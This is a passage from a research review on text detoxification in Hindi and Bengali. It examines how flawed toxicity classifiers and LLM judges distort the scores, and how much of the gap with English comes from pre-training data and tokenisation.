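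The uncertainty is even greater for Bengali. In the study by Mohsin and colleagues, unchanged originals had a style score of 0.37 and the best system's outputs scored 0.71. If every original was toxic and the classifier labelled every clean sentence as non-toxic, that system detoxified 54% of them. If the classifier mislabelled one clean sentence in ten as toxic, the figure would be 64%. Both estimates are unreliable if many of the originals were harmless to begin with.

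### A classifier that rejects clean Hindi

The TextDetox 2024 classifier seems to have had the opposite fault. The human rewrites had a joint score of 0.711 in English and only 0.298 in Hindi, although raters gave the same Hindi rewrites 0.965. The fluency metric, ChrF1, compares each output with these rewrites, so the rewrites themselves must have scored 1 on fluency, and the whole loss has to come from style and similarity.

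If the annotators' Hindi rewrites averaged about 0.8 in similarity to the originals, the classifier gave them an average probability of only about 0.37 of being non-toxic, compared with about 0.89 for English at the same similarity. If the Hindi similarity was higher, the probability was lower. A Hindi system that wrote exactly what the annotators wrote would therefore have scored about 0.3.

The measuring tools account for much of the apparent gap. Llama 3 with ten examples reached 73% of the score for human rewrites in English and 90% in Hindi. El Attar and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on the same sentences in 2026. If they used the same classifier, that model would reach 73% in English and 84% in Hindi, and its lower J score in Hindi would not be evidence of a gap.

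Rescaling doesn't make the Hindi scores reliable, though. Raters put Llama 3 closer to the human rewrites in English than in Hindi, the opposite of what the rescaled scores show. SmurfCat beat the human rewrites on the automatic score in Hindi, but raters placed it far below them. When a classifier gives most good rewrites low scores, a system can raise its own score by producing whatever the classifier accepts.

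### Replacing the old joint score

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, used the human ratings from TextDetox 2024 to test the competition's metrics and some alternatives. The ratings cover 20 systems and 100 toxic inputs in each of nine languages, including Hindi but not Bengali. The total is 16,600 outputs rather than 18,000 because not every system has ratings in every language.

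The old joint score agreed with human judgments less well than either of two new ones in every language. Its weakest part was ChrF1, which had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in English, Hindi and five other languages. The human scale may partly explain this, since a rewrite passed if it was no less fluent than its original. If nearly all the rewrites passed, the ratings had little variation for any metric to predict. ChrF1 was a much better measure of whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, so the old score in effect measured content twice.

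Protasov and colleagues replaced all three parts:

- For fluency, they used XCOMET-lite, a compact model that rates machine translations. It reads the original, the output and the human rewrite together, so it doesn't require the output to share the rewrite's wording.
- For content, they combined the output's similarity to the toxic original, with a weight of 0.4, and its similarity to the human rewrite, with a weight of 0.6.
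- For toxicity, they compared the classifier's verdicts on the original, the output and the human rewrite. An output scores 0 if it seems more toxic than the original, and 1 if it seems at least as neutral as the human rewrite.

The new toxicity score directly addresses the problem in Hindi. If the classifier wrongly gives a human rewrite a poor score, an equally good output still receives the maximum score. The new score matched human ratings more closely than the old one in every language except English, where the old one was slightly better. One would expect this if the classifier was already reliable in English and unreliable in the other languages.

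The rule may also explain why unchanged copies scored so much higher in TextDetox 2025, if that year's revised metrics use it. A copy is exactly as toxic as its original, so it avoids the penalty for being more toxic.

In Hindi, the full three-part score was closest to people's overall ratings. A simpler version without the separate content score did slightly better in English but clearly worse in Hindi. For content alone, the old measure, similarity to the toxic original, correlated best with human ratings in Hindi. Protasov and colleagues suggest that raters may favour outputs that stay close to the source wording. If so, raters are marking down free rewrites that keep the meaning.

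They also prompted six language models to act as judges. For toxicity, GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine languages, and Chinese was the only language in which the new classifier score beat every LLM judge. For content, the weighted similarity score beat the prompted judges in Hindi. For fluency, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was the best judge in Hindi by a wide margin.

After fine-tuning on human ratings, a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters was the best judge of English fluency, but it was much worse at judging fluency in most other languages. Its judgements of toxicity and content weakened less across languages. The organisers of TextDetox 2025 used a fine-tuned Llama of this size to judge those two qualities, which gives that year's Hindi results some support. However, the judge was trained on ratings of the 2024 outputs, so it may be less accurate on newer systems that make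 different mistakes.

### Correlations in English, Hindi and Bengali

Only Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compare metrics with human ratings in both Hindi and Bengali. Their Bengali data covers only sentiment transfer, so their detoxification data is limited to English and Hindi. The outputs came from GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and older fine-tuned systems. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

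| Quality and scorer | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi | Sentiment transfer, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: fine-tuned classifier | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Style: GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Style: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Content: BLEU | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Content: LaBSE similarity | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Content: BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Content: GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
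| Overall: combination of older metrics | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Overall: GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The toxicity classifier's results match human ratings no better in English than in Hindi, which is surprising if its accuracy was close to the previous year's 94.8% in English and 70.9% in Hindi. Accuracy on a test set of toxic originals and careful human rewrites is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on model outputs, many of which are only partly detoxified. The classifier's output is also limited to yes or no, while people could choose intermediate ratings. When the researchers restricted GPT-4 to two answers, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.61 in English and 0.60 in Hindi.

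Most automatic measures of content did better in Hindi than in English. BLEURT, a model trained to predict human quality ratings, is the clearest case. The paper's general conclusion that English shows better correlations doesn't fit these results. The metrics may have done worse in English because nearly all the English outputs kept their meaning, which would leave little variation to detect, while more of the Hindi outputs lost it.

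The results for the combined score cast the most doubt on published rankings. Mukherjee and colleagues took the best older metric for each of style, content and fluency and combined them in a geometric mean. On detoxification, this score had almost no correlation with people's overall ratings in either language. The fluency part is probably the cause, since the style and content parts each had some value. It used perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, whose correlations with human ratings of fluency were close to zero.

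Better combinations exist, but the best depended on the human ratings they were supposed to predict. Mukherjee and colleagues used those ratings to choose and weight newer metrics, and reached 0.63 in Hindi and 0.41 in English. GPT-4 matched the Hindi figure and easily beat the English one without such tuning. But LLM judges are not interchangeable. In Bengali, Llama 3.1 8B's style ratings tended to go down slightly when people's went up.

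### Where GPT-4's ratings differ from people's

Correlations show whether a scorer ranks outputs within a language as people do. Comparing scores between languages also requires the scorer to be equally strict in both, and the 2024 study includes data to check this for GPT-4. People and GPT-4 each rated samples of 50 sentiment-transfer outputs from the same systems. The table averages the ratings for four of these systems: few-shot GPT-3.5, few-shot Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and an older system called Joint.

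| Rating out of five | People, English | People, Hindi | Gap | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.47 | 3.82 | 0.65 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 0.62 |
| Content | 4.90 | 4.84 | 0.06 | 4.39 | 4.35 | 0.04 |
| Fluency | 4.80 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 3.86 | 3.39 | 0.47 |

People found the Hindi outputs as fluent as the English ones. GPT-4 rated the Hindi about half a point lower, so the fluency gap comes entirely from GPT-4's ratings. On style, GPT-4 and people gave nearly identical average ratings in each language, so they found almost the same gap.

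This strengthens the evidence from GPT-4's ratings of detoxification, which also put GPT-3.5 lower on style in Hindi than in English. GPT-4 was not harsher on Hindi style in sentiment transfer, the one task where people checked its ratings. That check is only indirect evidence for detoxification, because judging toxicity is a different skill from judging sentiment. Together with the classifier correction, the check suggests that most of the style gap in the 2024 study was real.

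GPT-4 rated the same four systems even lower for fluency in Bengali, at an average of 2.82, about a point below English. Nobody has published average human ratings in Bengali to compare this with. Human raters did not find the fluency gap that GPT-4 found in Hindi, so GPT-4's larger gap in Bengali is weak evidence that the Bengali outputs were less fluent.

### Judges that prefer translated text

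LLM judges can also overrate text that sounds translated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, call this "translationese bias". They had a judge choose between an answer from a human-made dataset and the same answer translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only pairs where it chose the same answer both times.

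In the version of the test for which they published figures by language, they also made the machine-translated answer factually or logically wrong, so choosing it was always a mistake. The table shows how often their base judge, a Qwen3 model with no further training, made that mistake on three datasets. It includes Amharic for comparison.

| Dataset | English | Hindi | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
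| Aya (open-ended questions) | 4.5% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 7.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| XL-Sum (news summaries) | 6.0% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 30.3% |

The judge did about equally well in Bengali and Hindi, although Zhang and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource. It made more mistakes in both than in English, but far fewer than in Amharic. The figures combine a preference for translated style with a failure to notice the error. Separating the two would require human-written answers with the same errors.

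Zhang and colleagues found signs that judges favour text that a model can easily predict from its English translation. They also found that judges prefer text whose internal representation is close to that of English. After ordinary fine-tuning, the judge's error rate in Bengali rose from 8.4% to 14.0% on Aya, though it fell slightly on the other two datasets. Their own method, which trains the judge to separate these cues from the quality of the answer, reduced the error rate to 4.3% on Aya and to under 2% on the others.

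Nobody appears to have tested this bias on detoxification. If it applies there, it would favour systems that translate a sentence into English and back, or that learned from translated pairs, as the best-scoring Bengali system did. This would make the gap with English look smaller than it is. In Russian, human raters scored backtranslation poorly because it lost meaning, so human rating would be the best safeguard.

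General tests of judging ability suggest that Bengali is harder than Hindi for LLM judges. On MM-Eval, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, GPT-4o was right 62.1% of the time in Bengali and 78.5% in English, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% in Bengali and 82.8% in English. MM-Eval doesn't include Hindi, but on M-RewardBench, a translated version of an English test, GPT-4o scored 84.0% in Hindi, compared with 86.0% on the English original. MM-Eval favours material by native speakers over translation, so its Bengali questions may be harder than its English ones. These judges are also no longer current. Still, a team can't assume that an LLM judge with a good record in Hindi will do as well on Bengali detoxification.

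### Toxicity tools for Hindi and Bengali

A widely used external scorer would at least make studies comparable, and for many years that scorer was the Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores comments for toxicity and, separately, for insults, profanity, threats and other kinds of abuse. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages, including Hindi and Hinglish but not Bengali.

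Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and won't help users move to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and warn that research has come to depend heavily on a single proprietary tool. The closure affects the main detoxification studies in Hindi and Bengali less than it affects tests of toxic generation, because those studies trained or chose their own classifiers.

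Perspective's toxicity scores weren't comparable across languages either. Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* reports on a 2025 study that found Perspective rated German texts significantly more toxic than the same content in English. A system that detoxified both languages equally well would therefore appear to do worse in German.

Researchers could use the 500 English pairs that Mukherjee and colleagues translated by hand to run the same check on any Hindi classifier, but Hindi speakers would first need to mark the sentences whose toxicity changed in translation. Several open classifiers cover Hindi, including the one that Protasov and colleagues used. Bengali has neither the matched sentences nor a toxicity classifier with published error rates on detoxified text. If native speakers labelled a few hundred Bengali outputs as toxic or clean, that would be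 enough to estimate the two rates in the correction formula.

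## How much of the gap comes from pre-training data

Correcting for the Hindi classifier's errors didn't remove the gap in the 2024 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, so measurement error can't explain all of it. Another possible cause is pre-training coverage, meaning how much text in a language a model was initially trained on. The same study allows a rough test of this, because some of its models were trained on a good deal of Hindi and Bengali text and others on very little.

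### What a model has to know

To detoxify a sentence, a model has to recognise the insult, find a neutral expression for the same thing, and fit it into a grammatical sentence. Recognising the insult is hard if the word rarely appears as one in the training data. In Hindi, fitting in the new expression can mean changing words that aren't rude in themselves. Replacing the familiar तू ("you") with the polite आप also changes the verb है ("are") to हैं. In one sample that Mukherjee and colleagues published, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B rewrote a demand to shut up using आप in the second part of the sentence, but left the order itself, बंद रख, in the form that goes with तू.

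The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. A model can learn grammar from newspapers and encyclopedias, but they contain few insults. Meta trained its OPT models on mostly English text, including Reddit discussions. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found that the largest model identified English hate speech better than GPT-3. They suggest that unmoderated social media text helped, but also that safety controls on GPT-3's public interface may have lowered its score.

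### How much Hindi and Bengali models see

Most large collections of training text draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) puts Hindi at 0.197% of the archive and Bengali at 0.108%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 58.2% of documents were in English in the version processed for the Falcon models. Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, wasn't among the 20 most common languages after English in that version.

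| Collection | Unit | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Pages | 58.2% (Falcon's version) | 0.197% | 0.108% |
| BLOOM's training data | Bytes | 30.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Whole web (estimate) | Pages | 20.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Million most visited sites (estimate) | Pages | 21.8% | 0.75% | 0.33% |

The last two rows come from OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which estimates how much of the web is in each language. If those estimates are roughly right, Common Crawl contains far less Hindi and Bengali than its size would suggest, and part of the shortage comes from how pages are collected. However, the two sources count differently. Common Crawl lists each page under the main language its software detects, so a page half in Hindi and half in English counts towards only one language.

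Developers can also change each language's share of the training data. Vaidya and colleagues report that Indian languages make up about 0.5% of Common Crawl but 7.72% of the multilingual collection that Google made from it. Google used that collection to train mT5, the basis of the mT0 models that did well in Hindi at TextDetox.

BLOOM is the best-documented example of a deliberate choice. BigScience, an open research collaboration, built it for 46 languages and had fluent speakers set the filters for each. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's 1.61 terabytes of training text include 485.0 gigabytes of English, 24.6 of Hindi and 18.6 of Bengali. These figures overstate the share of the two Indian languages, because most of their letters take three bytes in the standard encoding and English letters take one. English has about 20 times as many bytes as Hindi, but probably 50 to 60 times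 as many characters.

Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, find a similar order of magnitude for Bengali, with 67 English tokens for every Bengali one. They compare a collection of about 30 billion Bengali tokens with a separate one of about 2 trillion English tokens, so the ratio describes the text available to developers, not the data any particular model was trained on.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the pre-training data is in each language. Vaidya and colleagues found information on training data for only 17 of the 28 models they identified as usable in Indian languages. When developers of general multilingual models do add an Indian language, it is usually Hindi. Hindi is the only Indian language that Llama 3.1 officially supports, and Cohere's Aya 23 covers Hindi but not Bengali.

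### BLOOM, OPT and Falcon after the same fine-tuning

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B on the same 400 pairs for each task and language, with the same settings. BLOOM's pre-training data included Hindi and Bengali, while the other two models were trained mainly on English, although OPT's data included a little text in other languages. Such text is common in supposedly English collections. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) estimates that these collections contain between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens.

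The table shows the average of style accuracy, content similarity and BLEU after fine-tuning.

| Model | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 71.7 | 68.4 | 61.2 | 70.0 | 64.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 72.3 | 48.1 | 42.1 | 71.6 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 70.3 | 49.9 | 33.4 | 66.4 | 50.5 |

In English sentiment transfer, BLOOM, OPT and Falcon score within two points of each other. In Bengali, BLOOM leads OPT by 19 points and Falcon by 28.

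The averages understate how badly OPT did in Bengali, because a system that returns Bengali sentences nearly unchanged still gets about 40. OPT's style accuracy was 22.5, compared with 81.7 for BLOOM, so OPT left the sentiment of most sentences unchanged. Fine-tuning on 400 pairs had raised OPT's style accuracy from 54.1 to 91.7 in English, but the same number was not enough in Bengali, which was nearly absent from its pre-training data.

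Falcon failed differently, changing the sentences but losing much of their meaning. Its Bengali outputs had a content similarity of 51.0 and a BLEU of 8.3, compared with 76.3 and 27.6 for OPT. It scored lower than it would have by returning the input unchanged.

Size doesn't explain the difference, since the pattern is the same in smaller versions of the models:

- BLOOM-1B and OPT-1.3B averaged 69.8 and 70.5 in English sentiment transfer, but 59.6 and 40.6 in Bengali.
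- BLOOM-3B and OPT-2.7B averaged 71.4 and 71.3 in English, but 60.3 and 40.2 in Bengali.
- The smallest BLOOM, with 560 million parameters, averaged 51.0 in Bengali, which is better than the 43.8 of the 13-billion-parameter OPT.

BLOOM's style accuracy was 83.8 in Hindi and nearly as high in Bengali. Both figures are within ten points of its 91.2 in English, although Hindi and Bengali each made up less than 2% of its training data. A model evidently doesn't need similar amounts of text in each language. OPT was trained on roughly three times as much English as BLOOM, but scored only 0.6 points higher in English sentiment transfer and 1.6 points higher in English detoxification.

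### The smaller difference in Hindi detoxification

In Hindi detoxification, BLOOM led OPT by only 6.1 points, compared with 20.3 in Hindi sentiment transfer. The more likely explanation is that detoxification scores have much less room to differ, but pre-training coverage of Hindi could also matter less for removing insults than for reversing opinions.

OPT scored 58.0, about what it would probably get for returning the toxic sentences unchanged. BLOOM's score was roughly 70% of the way from there to the study's best. The weak Hindi toxicity classifier also makes differences in style accuracy look smaller than they are. BLOOM's style accuracy was at least 15 points higher than OPT's. Under the correction formula, that would correspond to a true difference of about 36 points if the classifier made the same kinds of error on both models' outputs.

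Falcon's average was even lower. The classifier accepted 68.8% of Falcon's outputs and 58.2% of OPT's, but Falcon's content similarity was only 61.3. Some of Falcon's apparent detoxification probably came from garbled sentences that lost the insult along with the rest of their meaning.

A lack of Hindi pre-training data can prevent a model from learning to detoxify Hindi text, even when it has training pairs. The sentiment results make it reasonable to expect the same in Bengali, but nobody has shown it.

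### What else differs between the models

BLOOM and OPT are similar in size and were trained on similar amounts of text, about 341 billion tokens for BLOOM and 300 billion for OPT. Apart from their training languages, the most important difference between them is the tokeniser. BLOOM's has a vocabulary of about 250,000 items drawn from all its languages, while OPT's was built for English. OPT therefore splits Hindi and Bengali into much smaller pieces, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from that of OPT's lack of training text in those languages.

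BLOOM's pre-training data also included related Indian languages, such as Urdu, Marathi, Nepali and Assamese, which may account for some of its skill in Bengali. The models also differ in architecture, and Mukherjee and colleagues didn't search for the best fine-tuning settings for each. These last two factors are less likely to explain the results, since they should also have affected English.

A language's share of the training data is also a poor guide when models are trained on very different amounts of text. BLOOM-7B was trained on at most about 4 billion tokens of Bengali. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which would include about 16 billion in Bengali if the language had the same share as in Common Crawl. That estimate is only illustrative, because Meta chose and filtered its own data. But a larger amount of Bengali text may help explain why Llama-3-8B, from the preceding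 generation, averaged 64.8 in Bengali sentiment transfer after fine-tuning, slightly more than BLOOM.

For the same reason, the failures of OPT and Falcon are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which were probably trained on far more Hindi and Bengali than BLOOM was. Those models may instead lack text containing the insults that Hindi and Bengali speakers actually use. Developers increasingly use translation to make up for the shortage of text in these languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents a new collection in 22 Indian languages, including a version of Hindi in Latin script. All of it is translated from English documents, such as web pages, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It could make models more fluent, but it's unlikely to teach them many of those insults.

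### Hindi in later training

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on instructions with good answers, and often on pairs of better and worse answers. The mix of languages in this later stage, known as instruction or alignment training, can differ from the mix in pre-training. A model may be pre-trained on a lot of Hindi text but then trained on instructions that are nearly all in English.

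BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM with instruction training in the same 46 languages, in similar proportions. Mukherjee and colleagues say they fine-tuned only base models, but their results include BLOOMZ. It did about as well as BLOOM: the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.2 in Bengali sentiment transfer and 63.5 in Hindi detoxification, compared with BLOOM's 61.2 and 64.1. Earlier instruction training in a language apparently adds little when the model is then fine-tuned on the task itself.

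Hindi data used in alignment, after pre-training, could matter more for a model that people only prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model by adding different amounts of Hindi to 200,000 English examples. The model's pre-training was already adapted to Hindi and stayed the same throughout, so any differences come from alignment.

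The Hindi examples were translated from English using "selective translation", in which a large language model translates the ordinary prose in an example but leaves code, formulas, web addresses and similar material unchanged. Another model then graded the translations, and the team kept those with full marks, about half.

| Training examples | Open questions (out of 5) | Maths | Following instructions | Conversation (out of 10) |
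|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 English | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 20,000 Hindi | 4.02 | 29.5% | 36.6% | not reported |
| 200,000 English and 20,000 Hindi | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% | 4.32 |
| 100,000 Hindi | 4.16 | 39.0% | 45.1% | not reported |
| 200,000 English and 100,000 Hindi | 4.15 | 40.9% | 46.4% | 4.62 |

All four tests were in Hindi. Adding 20,000 Hindi examples to the English ones raised the maths score by 8.6 points and improved the ratings for open questions and conversation. The score for following instructions rose by only 1.3 points on 848 prompts, which could be due to chance. According to Paul and colleagues, the benefits levelled off at around 60,000 Hindi examples.

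Adding English examples helped most when there were few Hindi examples. With 20,000 Hindi examples, it raised the maths score by 9.2 points and the instruction-following score by 8.9. With 100,000, the gains were 1.9 and 1.3 points. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since adding English made the smaller training set eleven times as large.

Selective translation beat Google's ordinary translation service in most of Paul and colleagues' comparisons. They also conclude that it did so consistently, but with their largest set, 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, the model trained on Google's translations did better in maths, instruction-following and conversation.

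None of these tests involves rewriting, so the results don't show gains in detoxification. They do suggest that a model that knows Hindi well can still underperform because of its later training, and that a fairly small amount of Hindi training data can correct some of this. Such data would be harder to make for detoxification. About 5% of the team's data was unsafe material, and because language models often refuse to translate such text, the team used Google's translation service for all of it. Nearly every example in a detoxification dataset could trigger such a refusal, and machine translation has softened insults in earlier Hindi and Russian data.

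### What a controlled test would vary

To test the effect of pre-training coverage properly, researchers would need to train several copies of one model with the same design, tokeniser and total amount of text, varying only the share in Hindi or Bengali. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same detoxification pairs, prompt it with the same examples, and ask native speakers to rate the results. To learn whether models need more Bengali text in general or more examples of Bengali insults, they could also train a second set of copies on equal amounts of Bengali from different sources, such as news and social media.

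Small models make such experiments affordable. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) trained a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch and studied the effect of adding high-quality English text. It reports that the English text improved the model without weakening its Hindi, but it studied general language ability, not detoxification.

A test that needs even less compute would take two copies of an existing model and continue pre-training one on Bengali text and the other on the same amount of English text. If the Bengali copy then learned more from the same detoxification pairs, the added Bengali text would be the likely cause.

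Mukherjee and colleagues, the TextDetox organisers and the Bengali corpus paper all compared finished models, which differ in tokeniser and training as well as language. None of them ran a controlled experiment to separate these factors. One may exist elsewhere, but without one in Hindi or Bengali, the BLOOM and OPT results can't show how much of the difference comes from the pre-training text and how much from the tokeniser.

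## How much of the gap comes from tokenisation

The same fine-tuning worked for BLOOM in Bengali but failed for OPT, whose tokeniser was built for English. Splitting Hindi and Bengali words into many tokens makes a model slower and more expensive to use, but it's less clear that it makes the rewrites worse. One experiment varied the tokeniser and the amount of Bengali text separately, and the tokeniser mattered much more. However, the experiment used small models that classify text and can't rewrite it.

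### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Most current tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the pieces of text that most often occur side by side. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, describes the usual version, which has four steps:

1. Convert the training text into bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Devanagari or Bengali character. The Hindi letter न ("n") is the three bytes E0 A4 A8.
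2. Cut the text into chunks, usually words, with a fixed splitting rule. No token can cross the edge of a chunk.
3. Start with the 256 possible bytes as the vocabulary. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, and add the joined pair as a new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

The English word "India" starts as five bytes and becomes a single token after four joins. The Hindi word for it, भारत, starts as 12 bytes, three for each of its four characters, so it takes 11 joins. If most of the training text is English, English pairs occur more often and fill most of the vocabulary before many Hindi or Bengali words are complete. In the worst case, the vocabulary has no token for any character in a script, so every character takes three tokens. This happens to Odia, another Indian language with its own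 script, in Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser, which averages 18 tokens per Odia word.

The splitting rule in the second step contributes to the gap, as does the shortage of Hindi text. The Unicode character standard classifies Hindi and Bengali vowel signs as marks rather than letters. GPT-2's rule ends a chunk wherever a run of letters ends, so it cuts भारत into भ, ा and रत, and the tokeniser can't merge these pieces however much Hindi text it is trained on. GPT-4's rule has a similar fault, which GPT-4o's corrects. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025), tokenisers trained only on Hindi needed 0.48 tokens per character with GPT-4's rule and 0.24 with GPT-4o's. The English figure was 0.21 with both.

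*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from replacing GPT-2's rule with Llama 4's in its own tokeniser. The average fell from 3.47 tokens per word to 1.36 in Hindi and from 4.72 to 1.74 in Bengali, while English barely changed. The paper's text describes a 38–40% improvement for Indian languages, but these figures from its table show a reduction of more than 60%.

### One sentence in three languages

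Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The table below uses published averages to estimate the number of tokens in "The government has ignored our problems", which has six words in English, eight in Hindi (सरकार ने हमारी समस्याओं को नज़रअंदाज़ किया है) and five in Bengali (সরকার আমাদের সমস্যাগুলো উপেক্ষা করেছে).

| Tokeniser | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 × 1.23 = 7 | 8 × 5.06 = 40 | 5 × 8.07 = 40 |
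| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 6 × 1.22 = 7 | 8 × 1.64 = 13 | 5 × 2.33 = 12 |
| Sarvam-30B | 6 × 1.24 = 7 | 8 × 1.39 = 11 | 5 × 1.68 = 8 |

Sarvam-30B is from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Shravan measured the fertility figures in the last two rows on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The GPT-4 row combines those figures with token counts for the same sentences from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026). The counts for this sentence would differ a little from the averages.

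Fertility overstates how inefficiently Bengali is tokenised, because a Bengali word often expresses what takes two or more words in English or Hindi. Arimbur and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the number of tokens needed for the same content. GPT-4 needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English and 5.90 times as many for Bengali. For GPT-4o, the figures fell to 1.57 and 1.72. For Sarvam-30B, they were 1.31 and 1.21, so Bengali took fewer tokens than Hindi.

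Most of the extra tokens have therefore disappeared in OpenAI's newer models. DeepSeek's current tokeniser still needs 2.81 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 2.03 times as many for Bengali. Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenisers of Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can't make the same comparison. All these figures come from formal text, and insults and slang may split into more tokens.

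### How splitting could harm a rewrite

The best-documented effect of tokenisation is on cost. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 97,300 in Bengali. The extra cost matters to a platform that rewrites millions of posts, but it doesn't affect the quality of each rewrite.

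Extra tokens also leave less room for text in the model's context, the maximum amount it can process at once. This is rarely a problem for detoxification, because the sentences are short. Ten worked examples, each a pair of 25-word sentences, come to 500 words. With GPT-4's old tokeniser, they would take up about 2,500 tokens in Hindi and 4,000 in Bengali. Even the first version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000.

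A more serious possibility is that the model doesn't recognise a slur because the tokeniser has split it into meaningless pieces. During training, a model learns a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it whenever the token appears. A common insult with its own token gets its own list, but a rarer one is split into fragments that also occur in thousands of harmless words, so the model has to recognise the combination. Misspelling the insult to avoid a filter may also change the fragments. This could plausibly explain missed insults, but no one appears to have tested it on Hindi or Bengali slurs.

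The closest evidence comes from Arimbur and colleagues, who checked whether tokenisers split ordinary Hindi words between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending. Only 13% of the splits inside words were in the right place for GPT-4, 20% for GPT-4o and 34% for Sarvam-30B, compared with 14% if words were cut after every character. The study didn't test whether models with better splits understand or write Hindi better.

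In Bengali, a tokeniser can split a politeness marker from its word. Hossain and Kabir (2026), in *Efficient Monolingual Pretraining in Low-Resource Settings*, found that one multilingual tokeniser detaches the chandrabindu, the small mark that distinguishes তাঁর, a respectful "his" or "her", from the ordinary তার. The mark is still there as a separate token and a model can learn what it means, so their argument that the split strips the word of its respectful function goes too far. But the model has one more thing to learn, and a polite rewrite may depend on it.

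Splitting could also cause errors in the words a model writes. When a model builds a Hindi character from three separate bytes, one wrong byte produces a different letter or an invalid character. The human ratings of sentiment transfer in the 2024 comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues are a partial test of this. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5, which has the same tokeniser as GPT-4 and uses about five tokens per Hindi word, scored 4.92 out of five for fluency in English and 4.90 in Hindi. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.88 in English and 4.22 in Hindi. Heavy splitting evidently doesn't prevent a capable model from writing fluent Hindi, though it may contribute to the errors of weaker ones.

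### Token counts and accuracy

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared token counts with how often models answer questions correctly. They tested two Mistral and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three question sets asked for a short fact, such as the capital of a county, and two were multiple-choice. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

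| Questions | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 32% | 28% |
| Countries | 78% | 34% | 28% |
| Official languages | 81% | 41% | 31% |
| Science and maths, multiple-choice | 61% | 42% | 42% |
| Humanities, multiple-choice | 66% | 46% | 42% |

Accuracy on the factual questions was 62–64% lower in Bengali than in English. Datta and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per byte rose. They suggest that inefficient tokenisation may be a key factor.

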